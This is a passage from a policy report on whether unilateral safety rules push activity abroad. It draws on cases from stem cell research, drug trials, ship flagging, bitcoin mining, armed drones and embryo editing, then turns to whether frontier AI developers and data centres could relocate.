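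Leading universities recovered almost completely, but other American institutions did not. Furman and colleagues think the leading universities found it easier to raise private money. Harvard's stem cell institute, for example, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006 and kept its embryonic stem cell work physically separate from federally funded research. American scientists also worked with colleagues abroad. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards.

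American output can fall relative to other countries' output without any work moving abroad. Suppose American scientists publish 40 papers a year and foreign scientists publish 60. If the Americans cut back to 20 and foreign output stays at 60, the American share falls from 40 to 25 percent, but the leakage rate is zero.

Furman and colleagues offer no clear evidence of extra work abroad. They found no significant rise in stem cell research overall compared with RNA interference. Their central estimate for 2004 to 2007 was a rise of 28 percent, but it was so imprecise that the true change could have been a fall or a much larger rise. Research output did grow quickly in some countries. Authors in Israel wrote 43 of the citing papers published up to 2001 and 348 of those from 2002 to 2007, an eightfold increase, while the American total rose less than fourfold. But Israel already had some of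 the field's leading scientists, so its output might have grown quickly even without the American limits.

### What moved and what stayed

Other researchers dispute that the United States fell behind. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells by subject, regardless of which earlier papers they cited. They found that, after an initial delay, the American share of these papers was about the same as its share of papers on RNA interference. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, report that the American contribution stayed high throughout the decade.

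The table gives the shares that Vakili and colleagues calculated for papers published up to 2010.

| Where the authors worked | Embryonic stem cell papers | RNA interference papers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 34% |
| Countries with permissive stem cell rules | 54% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive stem cell rules | 11% | 25% |

Most of the restrictive countries, which included Germany, Japan and Italy, made at least some embryonic stem cell research illegal. Their share of stem cell papers was less than half their share of papers on RNA interference. National attitudes to embryo research probably explain some of this difference, because they influence both the law and what scientists choose to study. Still, the contrast with the United States suggests that a legal ban reduces a country's share of research in a field much more than a limit on one source of funding does.

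In the United States, other funders filled the gap. Vakili and colleagues report that states provided $250 million for this research in 2007. Furman and colleagues put federal spending in 2005 at $24 million, about a tenth as much. Research became concentrated in states that paid for it, especially California and Massachusetts. But state money cannot explain the start of the recovery, because no state awarded research grants until December 2005.

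The national totals also obscure a shift in the work that the policy targeted. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*, separated papers on deriving new cell lines from papers on how the cells develop and how doctors might use them. The American share of papers on derivation fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 13.9 percent in 2002–2005. Over the same period, China's and the UK's shares each rose by 16.7 percentage points and South Korea's by 8.3 points. The American share of papers on how the cells develop rose from 25 to about 32 percent.

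This is fairly good evidence that permissive countries took over part of the restricted work while American scientists turned to work they could still fund. The numbers are small, because only 94 of the 993 papers Moon and Cho found concerned derivation. The American share must also have recovered after 2005, because it was 24 percent for the whole period from 1998 to 2008.

The American limits may have encouraged foreign competitors. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people working in regenerative medicine said that American reluctance gave their countries an opportunity. If those governments invested more for this reason, the limits caused some of the growth abroad.

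But fear of foreign progress was not always well founded. Moon and Cho describe how American scientists became alarmed about their country's restrictions after Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist, announced that he had made stem cell lines matched to individual patients. His results turned out to be fraudulent.

### Early drug trials in Australia and China

Drug developers can also choose where to test a new drug in people for the first time. These trials usually involve a few dozen volunteers and mainly examine safety and dosage. In the United States, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration its animal results and manufacturing details, then wait 30 days in case the agency objects. In Australia, most trials need approval from an ethics committee and the institution running the trial, and then the company only has to notify the national regulator. Small companies can also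 claim back 43.5 percent of eligible research spending, or A$1.74 million on a trial with eligible costs of A$4 million.

China has competed by making its regulator faster. The standard review period for a trial application is 60 working days, but in September 2025 the government introduced a 30-working-day review for some innovative drugs. Researchers at Chinese hospitals can also start and run some early studies themselves before a company applies for a formal trial.

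Companies may run trials in these countries for reasons other than escaping safety rules, such as Australia's refund or China's large number of patients. A shorter queue does not make a trial more dangerous either. The risk would rise if a company went abroad to skip an animal test that would have revealed a problem. Even then, a company that hopes to sell the drug in the United States has a reason to keep good records and protect its volunteers, because American regulators will eventually examine the results.

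Disasters in early trials are too rare for a comparison of countries' safety records to settle the matter. Two of the worst happened in London in 2006, when six volunteers became critically ill, and in Rennes in 2016, when one died. European regulators had approved both trials.

The competition for trials also differs from the banking and stem cell cases because it did not begin with a new American restriction. Australia and China made themselves more attractive, so a count of the trials they host would not give a leakage rate for American rules. A country that loses trials because of delays can often win some back by hiring more reviewers, without making reviews less thorough. The same would be true of a government office that tested AI models before release. A developer has much less reason to avoid a thorough three-week test if it can start right away than if it must first wait five months.

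### How closely AI training resembles lending or research

In banking, stem cell research and drug testing, activity mostly went to organisations that could already do it. Branches of foreign banks were already lending to British industries, Israeli and British laboratories already knew how to grow stem cells, and Australian hospitals already ran trials. Rivals therefore did not need years to build up, and the restricted companies and scientists did not have to move abroad. Strong institutions also mattered more than weak rules alone.

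Customers can easily switch suppliers of everyday AI services, as they can with bank loans. Frontier training is different, so regulating it should move activity to rivals outside the rules more slowly than the British capital requirements did, at least where those rivals lack spare computing power.

Stem cell research is a closer match to AI in some ways, because a small number of expert groups led the field and scientists in other countries wanted to catch up. But states and donors could fill its funding gap, whereas few of them could pay for a frontier developer's computing. Stem cell scientists also published their results, so Americans could learn from work done in Israel or China. Frontier developers keep many of their methods secret, so a country that lost its lead in AI might not be able to recover it from published research.

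The American limits on stem cell funding are also a poor guide to the effects of a binding AI law, because they did not restrict private money, which frontier AI developers mainly rely on. A law that limited training regardless of who paid for it would be more like the prohibitions in Germany or Italy, and a country that adopted one should expect to fall further behind, and for longer, than the United States did after 2001.

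The British case is most useful for deciding whom such a law should cover. If the law covered only companies headquartered in the country, a foreign developer could rent computing in data centres there and take over some of the restricted work, as the foreign branches did in London. Applying the law to every training run in the country would close that gap, but developers could still train abroad.

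## Case histories: ships, bitcoin mining, armed drones and embryo editing

In most of the studies of factories, banks and laboratories, some of the restricted activity moved but most of it stayed. People who argue against unilateral restraint can point to industries in which nearly everything seems to have left. Shipowners registered their fleets in other countries, bitcoin miners left China within months, and governments that could not buy American armed drones bought Chinese ones. By contrast, hardly anyone has so far moved human embryo editing to another country.

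Cases like these prove that almost all of an industry can move, and they show how companies manage it. They can't show how often this happens, because people prefer to write about striking cases. Suppose governments adopt 100 safety rules, and 5 of them each drive out almost a whole industry. If journalists and scholars write up 4 of those 5 but only 2 of the other 95, two thirds of the published cases will show an industry leaving, although only 5 of the 100 rules had that effect.

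### Ships under foreign flags

Every merchant ship must fly a country's flag, and that country's law governs the ship's safety, working conditions and pollution. Until a few decades ago, a Greek company's ship almost always flew the Greek flag. *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey, 2020) describes how owners now register their ships abroad instead. The owner chooses a country with an open register, which accepts ships from anywhere, then pays a fee and meets a few conditions, such as a limit on the ship's age. The ship might become Liberian without visiting Liberia or employing a Liberian sailor, and it can keep carrying the same cargo on the same routes. Critics call the flags of such countries "flags of convenience". International law requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag country, but lawyers disagree about what that means.

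The traditional seafaring countries restrained shipowners through their whole body of law, including taxes and employment rules. Countries such as Panama and Liberia offered shipowners an alternative, although American companies run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registers. An owner can change a ship's flag quickly, but the industry took decades to move. Vuillemey calculates that flags of convenience covered 19.6 percent of the world's containership tonnage in 1980 and 82.3 percent in 2019.

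ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* reports that the ten largest open registers account for 55 percent of the merchant fleet's tonnage. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) shows that Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands alone had about 45 percent of the world fleet's carrying capacity at the start of 2026. The newspaper To Vima reports that Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships in January 2025, of which only 562 flew the Greek flag.

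A foreign flag also lowers taxes and can hide who owns a ship, so these shares can't be read as leakage rates for safety rules. Vuillemey studied 1,715 large ships that ended their working lives between 2000 and 2019 and found that owners were more likely to adopt flags of convenience when freight rates were low. Companies that lost a ship at sea were also more likely to change the flags of their other ships within three months. Both findings suggest that owners change flags to save money, but we can't tell from them how much of the saving comes from weaker safety rules.

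Ships under flags of convenience have worse safety records on average, but the records vary widely between flags. *Flag states and safety* (Alderton and Winchester, 2002) compared casualty rates from 1997 to 1999 and found that flags of convenience did worse than national flags, and that the newer, faster-growing registers were the most likely to have poor records. Nævestad (2016) also found a higher risk under the newer flags of convenience but concluded that the flag is only one of several things that affect safety.

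Detention records provide more recent evidence. Port inspectors can detain a foreign ship that falls seriously below international standards. The table uses inspections in European and Canadian ports from 2023 to 2025, listed by flag in Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026).

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Share of inspections that led to detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% |
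| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23% |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 29% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% |

If detentions are a fair guide to danger, relative harm (*r*) is about 1.6 for a ship that moves from the Greek flag to the Liberian one and nearly 12 for one that moves to Cameroon's. These figures probably overstate the flag's own effect, because owners of run-down ships look for registers that will accept such ships. But the records also leave out ships that sail past Europe without entering a port, and the Paris MoU warns that some of these may be substandard. Still, most of the tonnage that left the traditional registers went to large open registers whose ships are only moderately worse than Greek ones, and the most dangerous flags cover a small part of the world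 fleet.

Foreign flags also help owners avoid responsibility for what happens to old ships. EU law requires ships with EU flags to go to approved recycling yards, but an owner can change the flag before the last voyage. Many owners sell the ship to a middleman, who registers it under a new flag and sends it to a beach in South Asia. Workers there break it up, and toxic waste and oil end up in the sea. Vuillemey found almost no such "last-voyage flags" in the early 2000s, but by 2019, 55.2 percent of ships at the end of their lives flew them.

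Owners often re-register ships in Comoros, Palau or St Kitts and Nevis before scrapping them, according to *Platform publishes list of ships dismantled worldwide in 2025* by the NGO Shipbreaking Platform, which campaigns against beaching. The group counts 321 ships scrapped in 2025 and says that 85 percent of the tonnage went to beaches in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. Many of those ships never had an EU flag, so the total does not measure how much scrapping the EU rule displaced. But a rule is unlikely to achieve much when owners can escape it by re-registering a ship just before it applies.

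### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners moved much faster than shipowners, in this case after China restricted mining. Miners run machines that compete to guess a number. About every ten minutes one machine wins, and its owner receives new bitcoins and transaction fees. The network's hashrate, its total guesses per second, measures how much computing power miners are using.

On 21 May 2021 a committee of China's State Council promised to crack down on bitcoin mining, citing financial risk. The government also wanted to save electricity and cut carbon emissions. Within four weeks, the four provinces with about 90 percent of Chinese mining had ordered miners to stop.

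China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban. It dropped from 75.5 percent of the world total in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, while the American share rose from 4.1 to 16.8 percent (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). Only changes after April 2021 can be effects of the ban. The table combines figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, with more recent estimates from Hashrate Index, an industry data service.

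| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 (Hashrate Index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The network's total hashrate fell by 38 percent in June 2021 (Rauchs, *Geographic shift*, 2021). It reached its lowest point on 27 June, at 57 quintillion guesses per second. By 21 December it had recovered to 194 quintillion, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 quintillion, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

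The figure of zero for China's share of bitcoin mining in August 2021 is misleading. China's reported share jumped to 22.3 percent the next month, and the Cambridge researchers doubt that miners could have built so many hidden sites so quickly. They think it more likely that many miners never stopped and instead hid their location by sending their internet traffic through other countries. Germany and Ireland had suspiciously large shares that summer, with little evidence of any real mining. Most Chinese machines must still have stopped for a while, because the world total fell, and hiding a machine's location would not have reduced it.

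Covert mining has continued in China. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, estimates that miners there now make about 115 quintillion guesses per second. Just before the ban, in May 2021, they made about 74 quintillion, or 46 percent of the network's 160 quintillion. By this measure, China has more mining now than when it was legal, although newer machines use less electricity for each guess. Reuters, in a November story carried by GulfBase (2025), attributed the revival to cheap electricity and a boom in data centres in some provinces.

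Kazakhstan lost the bitcoin miners it had attracted. Power cuts led its government to raise taxes on mining and pursue unregistered miners, and by 2026 the country was no longer among the world's top ten mining countries. A country that takes in an activity may also decide to restrict it after experiencing the consequences.

### Why the machines moved so quickly

Bitcoin mining needs electricity, an internet connection and a few staff, but no local customers. Many miners kept their machines in movable containers, and Chinese miners were already moving machines every year to follow cheap hydropower. In 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 percent at the start of the rainy season to 61.1 percent at its peak. Most bitcoin machines can't do other work, so an owner who didn't move them had to sell them or leave them idle.

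Bitcoin's design added another incentive. The software adjusts the difficulty of the guessing so that a winner appears about every ten minutes, however many machines are running. When 38 percent of the computing power disappears, the remaining 62 percent shares the same number of new coins, so each machine earns about 1.6 times as many. The ban therefore made mining more profitable wherever it was still allowed, and did so more automatically than restricting a company helps its rivals in any ordinary industry.

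George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, traced mining machines through customs records. After the ban, American imports of the machines grew 58 percent more than imports of similar electronic goods. Within the United States, the machines went mainly to states that already had large mining sites, such as Texas and Georgia, just as British bank lending went to places that were ready for it.

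George and colleagues expect AI data centres to be harder to move because they have more fixed equipment, such as advanced cooling systems, although companies can easily send computing tasks to a data centre in another country.

### Did the ban reduce emissions?

The full recovery in hashrate suggests a leakage rate close to 1, but George and colleagues got a much lower figure by measuring electricity. They compared China's four main mining provinces with its other provinces, and the five main American mining states with other states, before and after the ban. Monthly electricity use fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours in each Chinese mining province and rose by 419 in each American mining state. The leakage rate was therefore

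*L* = (5 × 419) / (4 × 1,692) ≈ 0.31

The figure for electricity from fossil fuels was 37 percent. Much of the extra American power came from old coal plants, which ran for 1.8 more hours a day in mining states while similar plants elsewhere were closing.

Hashrate recovered more fully than electricity use partly because miners were buying more efficient machines, which needed less power to make the same number of guesses. Some of the growth after June 2021 would have happened without the ban, so that part was not leakage.

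The estimate of 31 percent is probably too low because it leaves out Kazakhstan, whose share of world mining rose about half as much as the American share between April and August 2021. When George and colleagues analysed each country separately, they found a monthly fall of 4,679 gigawatt-hours in the Chinese provinces and a rise of 2,078 in the American states, which would make the leakage rate 44 percent. A comparison between whole countries put the American increase at 8,034 gigawatt-hours, more than the Chinese reduction, but George and colleagues consider that figure rather large, and it doesn't account for the weather.

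Some miners moved to places with dirtier electricity. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) estimates that mining produced 17 percent more carbon dioxide per unit of electricity in August 2021 than on average in 2020, partly because miners lost access to Chinese hydropower and moved to Kazakhstan, where power stations burn a lot of coal. The 17 percent is an average for all miners, including those who never moved, so the difference between the old and new locations must have been larger.

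But this method may make Chinese mining look cleaner than it was. It assigns miners the average electricity mix in their area, but George and colleagues found that the ban reduced fossil fuel generation even in Yunnan, where more than 80 percent of electricity is renewable. Without miners, the province could send more of its hydropower elsewhere.

If the new locations were a third dirtier than the old ones, the ban would still have cut emissions unless more than three quarters of the mining reappeared there. It probably did cut them, judging by the electricity estimates, but the hashrate figures alone would suggest the opposite. Anyone who cites this case as proof that restraint backfires should therefore say which measure they used.

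George and colleagues also describe leakage in which nothing crosses a border. In September 2022 Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, switched to a system that uses about 99.95 percent less energy. Its miners had used graphics chips, which can do many kinds of work, and some miners immediately switched to other currencies. This offset about 30 percent of the reduction in energy use, though the estimate is imprecise because the currencies use different puzzles.

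### Armed drones

The United States long refused to sell its most capable armed drones to many countries, following the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal 1987 agreement that now has 35 members and aims to slow the spread of missiles. The regime also covers large drones, because a drone that can carry a heavy load far enough could deliver a warhead. Its guidelines set what CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls "a strong presumption of denial" for exports of the largest systems, and the United States applied this to drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper.

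China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and its companies sold armed drones to several governments that could not get American ones. Jordan asked for American drones, was refused, and bought Chinese CH-4s. Iraq was flying CH-4s in combat by the end of 2015, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also bought Chinese models. Turkey, which is a member, became a major exporter with a drone too small to fall under the regime's strictest limits.

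Chinese companies took a few years to fill the gap, much longer than it took in bitcoin mining, because they had to develop and build the aircraft. Nobody has published a full list of the requests Washington refused, so the leakage rate cannot be calculated. Some buyers might have chosen Chinese drones even if Washington had agreed to sell.

The first Trump administration loosened the policy in July 2020, after what *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) describes as years of lobbying by American weapons manufacturers. *U.S. Aims to Expand Drone Sales* (Kimball, 2020) reported that the change could open drone sales to countries in the Middle East and Southeast Asia that the regime's guidelines had kept from buying. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and began treating large drones like fighter jets instead of missiles (Gordon, 2025, *US reinterprets arms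 control pact to ease military drone exports*).

Dent and Rumley (2025), in *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*, argue that the United States had constrained itself by refusing to sell armed drones. The argument has force, because the refusals did not stop wealthy governments from acquiring them and gave Chinese companies customers and experience. Washington also lost some influence, because a country that flies American aircraft depends on the United States for parts and training, and American sales come with conditions on how the buyer may use the weapons. CSIS even says that spreading American missiles and drones to selected countries is now part of the solution.

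The claim that restraint gained nothing is harder to support. In spring 2025 Saudi Arabia asked for more than 100 MQ-9s, according to The New Arab's *Trump to reinterpret 1987 missile treaty to sell heavy attack drones abroad*. It would be unlikely to have asked if its Chinese drones had been as good. Jordan put its Chinese CH-4s up for sale in 2019, only a few years after buying them. For about a decade, the American policy seems to have left some buyers with fewer or less capable drones than they wanted. Whether that was a benefit depends on what they would have done with better ones.

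The evidence on harm is also mixed. The United Arab Emirates used Chinese drones in Libya's civil war, despite a United Nations arms embargo. American conditions might have prevented this, but Saudi Arabia and its allies killed many civilians in Yemen with American aircraft and bombs. *r* could be close to 1 if harm depends more on the buyer's conduct than on the seller's rules.

Loosening the policy may also do harm that takes years to appear. The regime exists mainly to restrain missile sales, and it cannot enforce its guidelines, so it depends on its members' willingness to follow them. If the United States can reinterpret the guidelines on its own when it wants to sell drones, other members can do the same for missiles. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that Washington wants to make American companies more competitive abroad, so the government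 now has a commercial reason to prefer the looser reading.

### Embryo editing

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The edits were meant to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment as reckless, partly because edited genes can pass to later generations. He then spent three years in a Chinese prison for practising medicine illegally, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. China later made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. Other countries already had restrictions, and in the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications for such trials.

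No birth from an edited embryo has been confirmed since He Jiankui's experiment. If dangerous work always moved to the least careful country, someone should have continued He's experiments. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist, said in 2019 that he wanted to produce more edited babies, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature and he is not known to have gone ahead.

In 2025, companies began to show interest in editing embryos, among them Bootstrap Bio in California, Manhattan Genomics in New York and Preventive in San Francisco. NPR (2025) quotes Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, as saying that people had been "burying our head in the sand" while the tools improved dramatically. Two of the companies reportedly looked for places with fewer restrictions. The Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes such work, cites a Bloomberg report that Bootstrap Bio might start trials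 in Honduras in 2026 or 2027 (*The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*). Preventive considered the United Arab Emirates, according to *Build-A-Baby* in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics.

Very little has come of these plans. A report republished by Cybertechmag (2025) found in October 2025 that none of the three companies had significant staff or facilities. Bootstrap Bio stopped operating later that year. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 (Undark, 2026). Its co-founder Cathy Tie blamed a conflict between the founders, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*. The remaining company, Preventive, has not announced a trial.

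These failures are weak evidence that the restrictions work, because the two companies closed over money and personal disputes. The law may have contributed by making investors cautious, but the science was also not ready. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) describes how far the field still is from clinical use. Editing can cause unintended changes elsewhere in the genome. Demand is also limited, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose one without it.

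Moving the work abroad would not be especially difficult. A fertility clinic costs far less than a steelworks, and Harrington estimates that editing an embryo would cost only about $5,000. Doctors have also gone abroad to avoid American rules before. In 2016 John Zhang, a fertility doctor from New York, announced the birth of a baby with DNA from three people. He had transferred the embryo in Mexico because the procedure was not allowed in the United States.

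The restraint on embryo editing has therefore held while few people had much to gain by breaking it. The shared rules probably helped, because they left companies few places to go, and any scientist who joined one risked losing their career and perhaps going to prison. If researchers made editing reliable and parents began to want it for more than preventing disease, a single permissive country with one competent clinic could attract customers from around the world. Bootstrap Bio's reported interest in Honduras suggests some founders had already thought of this.

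## Where AI companies, computing and customers have gone

Few governments have put binding safety limits on AI, and those limits are too recent for before-and-after studies like the ones on factories and banks. But developers have already chosen where to base themselves, build data centres and release their models, and customers have chosen between American and Chinese suppliers. These choices give some idea of how easily each part of the industry can move.

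### Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, argues in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that a frontier developer probably couldn't carry out a threat to leave the United States. It thinks the president could easily stop the company and probably would.

A company that wanted to escape the American government's power altogether would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad. If it kept renting American data centres, it would still depend on suppliers the government controls.

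If an AI company tried to move abroad, its chips would be the easiest part for the US government to stop. AI chips are subject to export controls, which the president can tighten without asking Congress, and sending a chip abroad counts as an export even if the company still owns it. Money is nearly as easy to stop. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows a president who declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, and a company could hardly set up in another country without such transactions. Breaking either law is a crime, so executives who did so would risk prison.

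Redwood Research also considers whether a company could move abroad secretly or leave its property behind. Smugglers usually move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer would need to move millions, and hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan. A company that abandoned its chips would struggle to replace them, because chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software and the US government could press them not to sell. International banks would avoid the company to protect their American business. If the company also left its models behind, its staff would have to rebuild them from memory while competitors continued their own work.

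Few other places have enough computing power. *The Frontier AI Scale-Up Problem* (Roupakia, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and Europe about 5 percent.

In June 2026 the government used its export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models for almost three weeks. Since it was willing to do that, it would probably also stop a frontier developer from leaving the country.

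### Moving without leaving

The main weakness of Redwood Research's argument is that the government doesn't have to use any of these powers. If Congress passed a strict safety law over the president's objections, the president might let a company move to a friendly country. The Trump administration has already been fairly relaxed about chip sales abroad. Redwood Research replies that chip sales bring profits and jobs to the United States, while a departing developer would take them away, and that the government can stop chip sales later but can't easily make a company come back. This reply is plausible, and politicians in both parties want to keep AI companies in the country.

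The law is also less certain than the argument implies. The emergency powers do not cover "informational materials", and in 2020 federal courts relied partly on that exception when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that the trained parameters of its models also count as informational materials. It might win, but it would need investors and banks willing to wait for the courts to rule.

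A company could also move much of its work abroad gradually, by keeping its headquarters in San Francisco and building each new data centre in another country, so that no single step looked like a departure. Redwood Research expects the government to resist gradual moves too, and cites a Biden administration rule that would have made companies keep at least half their computing in the United States. But the Trump administration rescinded that rule and has encouraged American companies to build in the Persian Gulf.

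A safety law that covered every training run by an American company would still apply to a run in Abu Dhabi. If the law covered only domestic data centres, a developer could avoid it by renting computing elsewhere, as it could with a state law.

Some Chinese developers already do something similar. American export controls keep the best chips out of China, so they rent them in other countries. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held the data for training an AI model in a rented data centre there. Their company moved only the training run out of China. These developers were avoiding a foreign trade restriction rather than a domestic safety rule, but the same method would work against a badly drafted safety rule.

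Export controls cannot keep engineers in the country. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could probably leave with their own money. If a strict rule made American laboratories less attractive, some of their staff might join foreign rivals without any company relocating. This would be slow, and the engineers would arrive without their old employer's chips or models, but a rival shorter of expertise than of computing power could gain a lot from a few dozen of them.

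Redwood Research's case is therefore convincing about a sudden, complete departure but much weaker about a gradual shift of computing and staff. It also applies only to the United States. A British or French start-up that disliked its government's rules could move to California, and neither government has comparable control over the chips it would need there.

### Countries that advertise light rules

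United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome in one country might move their work to another with fewer rules. It gives no example of a developer that has done so. The leading American developers all still have their headquarters in the United States.

The best-known recent case of an AI company changing countries is Manus, a Chinese company that makes an AI agent. It moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and laid off much of its Chinese staff. The move seems to have had more to do with American limits on investment in Chinese AI than with safety rules. Manus also built its product on other companies' models, so it was not a frontier developer. The move did not put Manus beyond the Chinese government's reach, since China's commerce ministry announced, when Meta agreed to buy the company, that it would examine whether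 the deal complied with Chinese export rules.

Some governments hope to attract AI companies by promising not to regulate them. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) reports that in June President Javier Milei of Argentina made a "commitment to keep AI unregulated" the first pillar of his plan for the industry. He invited technology companies to set up in Buenos Aires, which he compared to 17th-century Amsterdam. His government has also proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents could own and run. A human would still have to answer for its debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026).

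Milei is also offering a tax cut through a bill that would lower corporate income tax from 25 to 15 percent for projects worth at least $1 billion in AI and other new industries. The lower house passed it in June by 130 votes to 106, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026), but by early November the Senate had not yet passed it. Universidad Austral's *Mega AI data centers* (2026) notes that the bill contains no environmental requirements, unlike similar schemes elsewhere in the region.

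The response so far has mostly been meetings. ABC News' *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026) reports that representatives of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Oracle have visited Milei or his aides. A Polish energy company plans a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia but has not found a customer for it, and a large Argentine power company is looking for a developer to build another. Argentina still trails its neighbours in the competition to become the region's data centre hub.

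Investors who do like Patagonia mention its empty land, strong winds, cold climate and natural gas. In the United States and Europe, they have to compete with residents for electricity. They would have the same reasons to choose Patagonia even if Argentina had strict rules on AI models. If OpenAI rented a data centre there, it would still be part of an American company's operations, and most of the customers would be elsewhere. Argentina might gain some construction work and tax revenue without attracting any dangerous research.

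Light rules could matter more to a small company with an unusual plan, as they did to the embryo-editing start-ups that looked at Honduras. But training a frontier model takes far more money and equipment than running a fertility clinic, and Argentina's promise doesn't provide either.

### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

Data centres have moved in response to local limits, though not in response to AI safety rules. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because the government was worried about land, power and its climate targets. Existing data centres were using about 7 percent of the country's electricity. The government began accepting applications again in 2022, under strict conditions on energy efficiency, and in 2023 it chose four projects with a combined capacity of about 80 megawatts.

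Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, where land and electricity were cheaper. Johor's data-centre capacity grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,300 in 2024, including sites that were planned or under construction.

This looks like complete leakage, but Johor grew by much more than Singapore held back. Over about five years, mostly before the pause, Singapore approved 14 data centres with a total capacity of 768 megawatts, or roughly 150 a year. If it had gone on at that rate, three years without approvals would have prevented about 450 megawatts. Even if all of that went to Johor, it would explain only about a third of the growth there:

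450 / 1,290 ≈ 0.35

The rest must have had other causes, such as the AI boom and Chinese companies' need for computing outside China. The true share could be higher, because without the pause Singapore would probably have approved more data centres once the AI boom began. But nobody could calculate a leakage rate from Johor's total.

For carbon emissions, *r* was 1.9. Malaysia burns much more coal than Singapore, so each unit of electricity from its grid produces nearly twice as much carbon dioxide. The break-even leakage rate is therefore 1 / 1.9, or about 53 percent. If more than that share of the blocked capacity reappeared in Johor, the pause increased emissions. This is quite possible, since Johor is so close. The pause did save land and electricity in Singapore, which was a large part of its purpose.

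Singapore's existing data centres stayed, and only new ones went elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in carbon markets, which had a clearer effect on where companies invested than on where they produced. A limit on computing in one country could therefore look harmless for a year or two while companies planned their next sites abroad. This delay would be much shorter than for steelworks, because frontier developers replace and expand their equipment so quickly.

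A model trained in Johor is no more dangerous than the same model trained in Singapore. Singapore's pause on new data centres shows how quickly they can go to a neighbouring country, but it gives no reason to think that safety work would suffer from the move. Johor has also begun to reject some projects because of the water and power they would need. The drawbacks became clearer once the industry was there, as they did in Kazakhstan after the bitcoin miners arrived.

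### The build-up in the Gulf

The Gulf states have attracted far larger plans by offering cheap energy, state money and quick permission to build. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, several times Singapore's total. OpenAI agreed to take part in the first gigawatt. Saudi Arabia set up a state-owned AI company, Humain, with similarly large ambitions.

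American companies did not go to the Gulf to avoid American safety rules, since hardly any existed in early 2025 and Washington itself promoted the projects. Washington also kept control over how fast the projects could grow, because shipping advanced AI chips to the Gulf requires an American export licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42, an Emirati company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. The combined 70,000 is a small fraction of the millions that Redwood Research thinks a relocating frontier developer would need.

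The planned sites would hold far more chips than those first licences cover, so the Gulf could eventually have enough computing for frontier training. The American government would then have less power over that computing than over a data centre in Texas. It could refuse to license more chips, but it could not send in inspectors without the host country's permission, and the host might take over the equipment in a crisis. If Washington wants safety rules to cover this computing, writing them into the licences before the chips leave would be much easier than imposing them afterwards.

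### Models that reached Europe late

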